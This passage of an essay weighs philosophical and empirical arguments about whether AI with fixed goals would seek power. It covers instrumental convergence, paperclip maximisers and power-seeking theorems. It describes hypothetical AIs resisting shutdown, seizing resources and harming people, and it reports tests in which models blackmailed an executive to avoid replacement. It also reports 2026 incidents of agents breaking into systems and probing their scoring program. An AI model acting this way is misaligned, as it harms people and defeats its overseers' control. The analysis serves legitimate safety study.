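More exact wording wouldn't permanently fix what a goal means. A designer could specify the length of the wire in metres, but scientists define the metre in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and a better theory of physics might change what those terms mean. Totschnig thinks we can't foresee how a very intelligent machine will come to understand the world, so we can't foresee how it will interpret its instructions. He considers a machine that reinterprets its instructions to be choosing its own goal for all practical purposes.

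Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and it would drop any goal that lacked this support. He concludes that we don't need to fear a paperclip machine, but also that we can't count on building an obedient servant.

His point about meaning is good, but a machine can revise what it counts as a paperclip without giving up the goal of making paperclips. His argument about authority is weaker. A machine could understand that people justify their goals by appealing to values without needing to justify its own. By definition, an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so the machine may find no further value behind the goal and still pursue it.

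A computer scientist who published a reply to Totschnig agreed that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine with such a rigid idea of a paperclip. But she saw this as a limit on our imagination, which doesn't prove that the machine is impossible. She also argued that the claim that a machine would never change its goal assumes it can predict the results of its actions perfectly, which no machine can do. For example, it might rewrite part of its program to run faster and alter its goal by accident.

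The reply adds that many programs don't try to maximise anything. A program might make enough paperclips, stop, and choose its next task according to a broader aim, such as serving humanity. It might take up and drop so many smaller goals that most people would call it autonomous, though Totschnig could say that it isn't fully autonomous because its broader aim never changes. If people could build that aim in accurately, which nobody yet knows how to do, the program might be both autonomous and friendly.

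Even if a machine could revise its final goals, that might not make it more capable. A program that schedules hospital operations needs up-to-date information about which surgeons are ill and which theatres are free. Being able to abandon the goal of treating patients wouldn't improve its timetables.

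## Would a single fixed goal make an AI dangerous or helpless?

A program that schedules hospital operations can work well without evaluating its goal. Bostrom expects a far more capable machine with one fixed goal to gather power and resources to our detriment. Heylighen thinks such a machine would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities long before it could do us much harm. The "values" in dispute are final goals, but who is right depends largely on what guides the machine's search.

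### Many goals, the same means

Drivers going to different towns nearly all have to stop for fuel. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this comparison to explain the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro wrote about such goals in 2008, calling them "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would have unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and listed five things that would help with almost any final goal:

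- staying in operation
- keeping the same final goal, so that the agent goes on working towards it
- getting better at reasoning
- having better technology
- having more resources, such as matter and energy

The usual example of a dangerous AI with a single fixed goal is the paperclip maximiser. It isn't hostile to people, but it would resist shutdown because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It would also try to get more metal, energy and factories. It would have reason to harm people, since they might try to stop it and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Bostrom makes the same argument about a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, since more computers would let it calculate more digits. Such a machine might cooperate with us for years, then turn against us as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without us.

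A modest goal might not make an AI safe. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count to remove any remaining uncertainty, much like a reasoning model with no penalty for length, and it could keep acquiring more computers to do the checking.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to know much itself. An agent with equally strong rivals or no easy way to expand may not find more resources worth pursuing. He expects convergence to be strongest in a superintelligence that nobody can effectively oppose.

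### An endless list of obstacles

Heylighen doubts that a machine with one overriding goal could get that far. To remove everything that might interfere with making paperclips, it would need to list obstacles such as termites, rust, floods, software bugs and burrowing rodents, then find the best remedy for each. The remedies also interact. Replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust, and replacing the metal with concrete introduces concrete rot. With only 50 obstacles and four possible remedies for each, there would be 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations to compare, and the real list has no end. Heylighen concludes that the machine is "astronomically unlikely" to acquire the power to exterminate us.

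He is right that no machine could remove every possible obstacle or find the best of all possible plans. But managers of real paperclip factories, which also face termites and rust, deal with the likely problems without ever listing all the possible ones. Suppose a plan faces 1,000 possible obstacles, any of which would ruin it. Ten have a 5% chance of happening, and the other 990 have a 0.001% chance each. A machine that prepares for none of them has about a 59% chance of success. If it prepares only for the ten most likely, its chance is about 99%.

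It can also deal with many obstacles after they appear. If a conference hall floods, for example, the AI can find another one without having foreseen the flood.

Heylighen could reply that the machine must still know which ten obstacles are likely, and that managers know this because many values guide their attention. But a machine with one goal can learn where to look, as AlphaZero did, or take guidance from people where there is no clear score. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes existing agents in which a language model plans how to reach whatever objective a user types in. The user could give such an agent one objective and never change it.

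Heylighen thinks forcing a language model to optimize for one measure would make it less creative, because it would reject any line of thought that didn't contribute directly to that measure. That would be true of a machine that counted paperclips after every step, but one that estimated how many paperclips each step would eventually lead to could spend a year studying metallurgy before it made any.

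He also thinks that broad aims such as power and resources make the explosion worse, because there are so many ways to pursue them, but they can just as well make it smaller. Tarsney mentions money, energy and computing power as all-purpose resources, which can improve an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do. So it seems that an agent with such resources can leave a good deal of planning undone. A factory manager with £200,000 in the bank can replace a roof, a machine or a bad batch of wire without having predicted which would fail. Extra time also helps, because it lets her try again. Unlimited power would be far harder to get than a bank loan, but an agent can look for the next useful resource without a plan for acquiring all of them.

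Heylighen himself warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, he writes, those that spread best would take over and might compete with us for electricity. A computer virus spreads without listing anything that might stop it. Heylighen would say that the AI agents had evolved values of their own, and that distinction is fair, but his example still describes machines that pursue resources effectively in a world too complicated for them to analyse.

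### Can anyone prove that agents seek power?

Bostrom's argument is informal, and other researchers have tried to make it exact. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied agents that move among a limited number of states, collect a reward in each, and always choose the actions that earn the most reward.

In a simple example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of three corners. Each of these four outcomes has a different reward, and the robot cares only about where it ends up. The rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a corner gets it in the other 18, so the robot will avoid switching itself off in three-quarters of the possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, that across the possible arrangements of rewards, an agent's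 best choice tends to be the one that leaves more options open. They conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this supports the fear of an AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent can avoid shutdown without harming anyone, and that the step from avoiding shutdown to harming people is only a conjecture. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the robot can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has a thousand states and the room has three corners, we would conclude from counting options that most robots will go to Dreamland. In that case, we could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. Thorstad suspects that a clever robot would see that counting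 one sheep is much like counting another, but if so, we can't predict what it will do from the number of options.

Thorstad also questions what shuffling the values assigned to outcomes can show about a trained machine. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He didn't acquire his values at random, and a trained AI doesn't either. This seems right, and it limits what we can predict from any theorem about random goals.

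Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires. He finds that rational agents would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and to keep the desires they have, as Bostrom expected. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. For example, an AI that makes paperclips could not buy steel from people if it had killed them all.

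Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim about power. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, that it faces a finite number of choices and chance events, and that we know nothing about its preferences except that it has some. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities.

Suppose an agent cares about which of three companies wins a contract. At present it can give any one company a 50% chance, leaving the others with 25% each. With more money, it could raise that to 80%, leaving the others with 10% each. If it values a win for its favourite at 1 and any other result at 0, the money raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. It would accept a 30% risk of ending up with 0 to get the money, because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is still more than 0.5. Tarsney proves that when one position extends an agent's range of options in every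 direction like this, practically any agent that isn't indifferent will choose it, and will run at least some risk to get it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose a company will choose its next director by drawing lots among ten candidates. An agent can either remove one candidate or give one candidate three tickets in the draw while the others keep one each.

- An agent that dreads one candidate and likes the other nine should strike off the name. It is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the extra tickets would leave a one-in-twelve chance of the candidate it dreads.
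- An agent that wants one candidate and nobody else should take the tickets, which give it a 25% chance. Striking off a rival would give it only 11%.

We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about what it wants. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. He thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because they could then bring about almost anything they wanted. It is much less informative about agents surrounded by strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky.

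One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has complete power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could gain power only by taking it from the others.

These results don't answer Heylighen's argument, because they concern what would be worth having if the agent could work out how to get it. The proofs assume that the agent always acts in the best possible way, which means it has, in effect, already finished the search that Heylighen thinks would defeat it.

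### Would more values make it safer?

Heylighen also argues that a mind needs many partly conflicting values. When we are hungry, we eat without restraint and remember that we want to lose weight only once we are less hungry. When an animal approaching something interesting hears a twig crack, fear takes over from curiosity. Heylighen thinks such conflicts make a mind flexible. He also thinks they make it moderate, because an extreme solution that serves one value usually conflicts with several others.

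Thorstad makes a similar point about power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So to expect a catastrophe, we have to think that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would disempower humanity to get it, not just that power would be useful to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states. A state that seeks power may still care a little about people in other countries, and that can be enough to stop it from destroying every rival.

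This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a machine will pursue something no matter what it must sacrifice, just because that thing is useful. But having several values makes a machine safer only if they include the right ones and those carry enough weight. A machine that wants both paperclips and staples is no safer than one that wants only paperclips. Even a machine that cares about people may be dangerous, as Thorstad acknowledges, if it can gain enough of something else to outweigh the harm to them. A machine that values a human life as much as a million paperclips will build a factory that kills ten people if the factory makes 20 million extra paperclips.

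The machine wouldn't build the factory if it valued each extra paperclip less than the last, or if it treated killing as forbidden whatever the gain. Heylighen allows for absolute values like this prohibition on killing. A machine could obey that prohibition while pursuing only paperclips, so the moderation he hopes for depends more on which limits a machine respects than on how many goals it has.

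Flexibility also probably does not require several final goals. Russell's example, the Count of Monte Cristo, lives for revenge, yet he uses money against one enemy, scandal against another, and disguises whenever he needs them. Although he is fictional, readers don't find him too single-minded to plan.

An AI with a single goal might choose to change it, though. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser that realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they wouldn't believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its final goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

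Changing its goal can be the better choice even by the machine's old standard. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving if it keeps its goal, and would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survived. If it changes its goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving but would make only 500 tonnes. The change raises its expected output from 100 tonnes to 450. Bostrom had already listed credible promises among the exceptions to his claim that agents will protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject the claim more generally, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

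The bargain works only if others can see that the machine has changed and are strong enough for their reaction to matter. Miller and his co-authors accept that a machine that was already by far the most powerful agent would have no such reason to change. Negotiation might therefore moderate a machine's values while it still needs us, but it does not protect us from one that becomes dominant before it has to negotiate.

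### Blackmail by email

Heylighen also holds that today's language models avoid harmful steps because the human values they have absorbed make such steps implausible. This claim is easier to test because these models already exist. But elsewhere in the paper, he grants that a model trying to save its user's job might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training models to refuse.

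Anthropic had tested something very similar. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead anyway. The models hardly ever misbehaved when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between their goals and the firm's.

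Critics object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails and left the model few gentler ways to protect itself. Anthropic acknowledged this and said that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. A model might also have guessed that it was in a test, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (7%). If it had misbehaved only because it recognised a test, we would expect the opposite, though what a model writes about its own beliefs may not be reliable.

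We therefore can't infer much from the rates about how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But the objection doesn't help Heylighen. If the emails read like a story in which blackmail was the obvious next scene, the models took a harmful step because it was plausible.

Stuart Russell imagined a machine that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if curing cancer were its only aim, and it answered no, giving sensible moral reasons. This reassuring answer fits Heylighen's view, but it doesn't show how the model would act. The models that blackmailed an executive could also identify what was wrong with blackmail. Still, the blackmail experiment doesn't show that a model would do anything as extreme as exterminating humanity.

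In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so absorbing human values had not made such break-ins practically impossible.

These cases don't show what a machine with one fixed final goal would do, because people had set the agents' tasks, and the same models would take up different tasks for the next user. METR judged that the agents in the largest of the 2026 incidents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked, which looks like narrow pursuit of a task. The blackmail is harder to classify. Some models attempted it when they faced replacement but had no goal that conflicted with the firm's, so they may have been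 protecting themselves, or continuing the story as they thought an AI in that position would.
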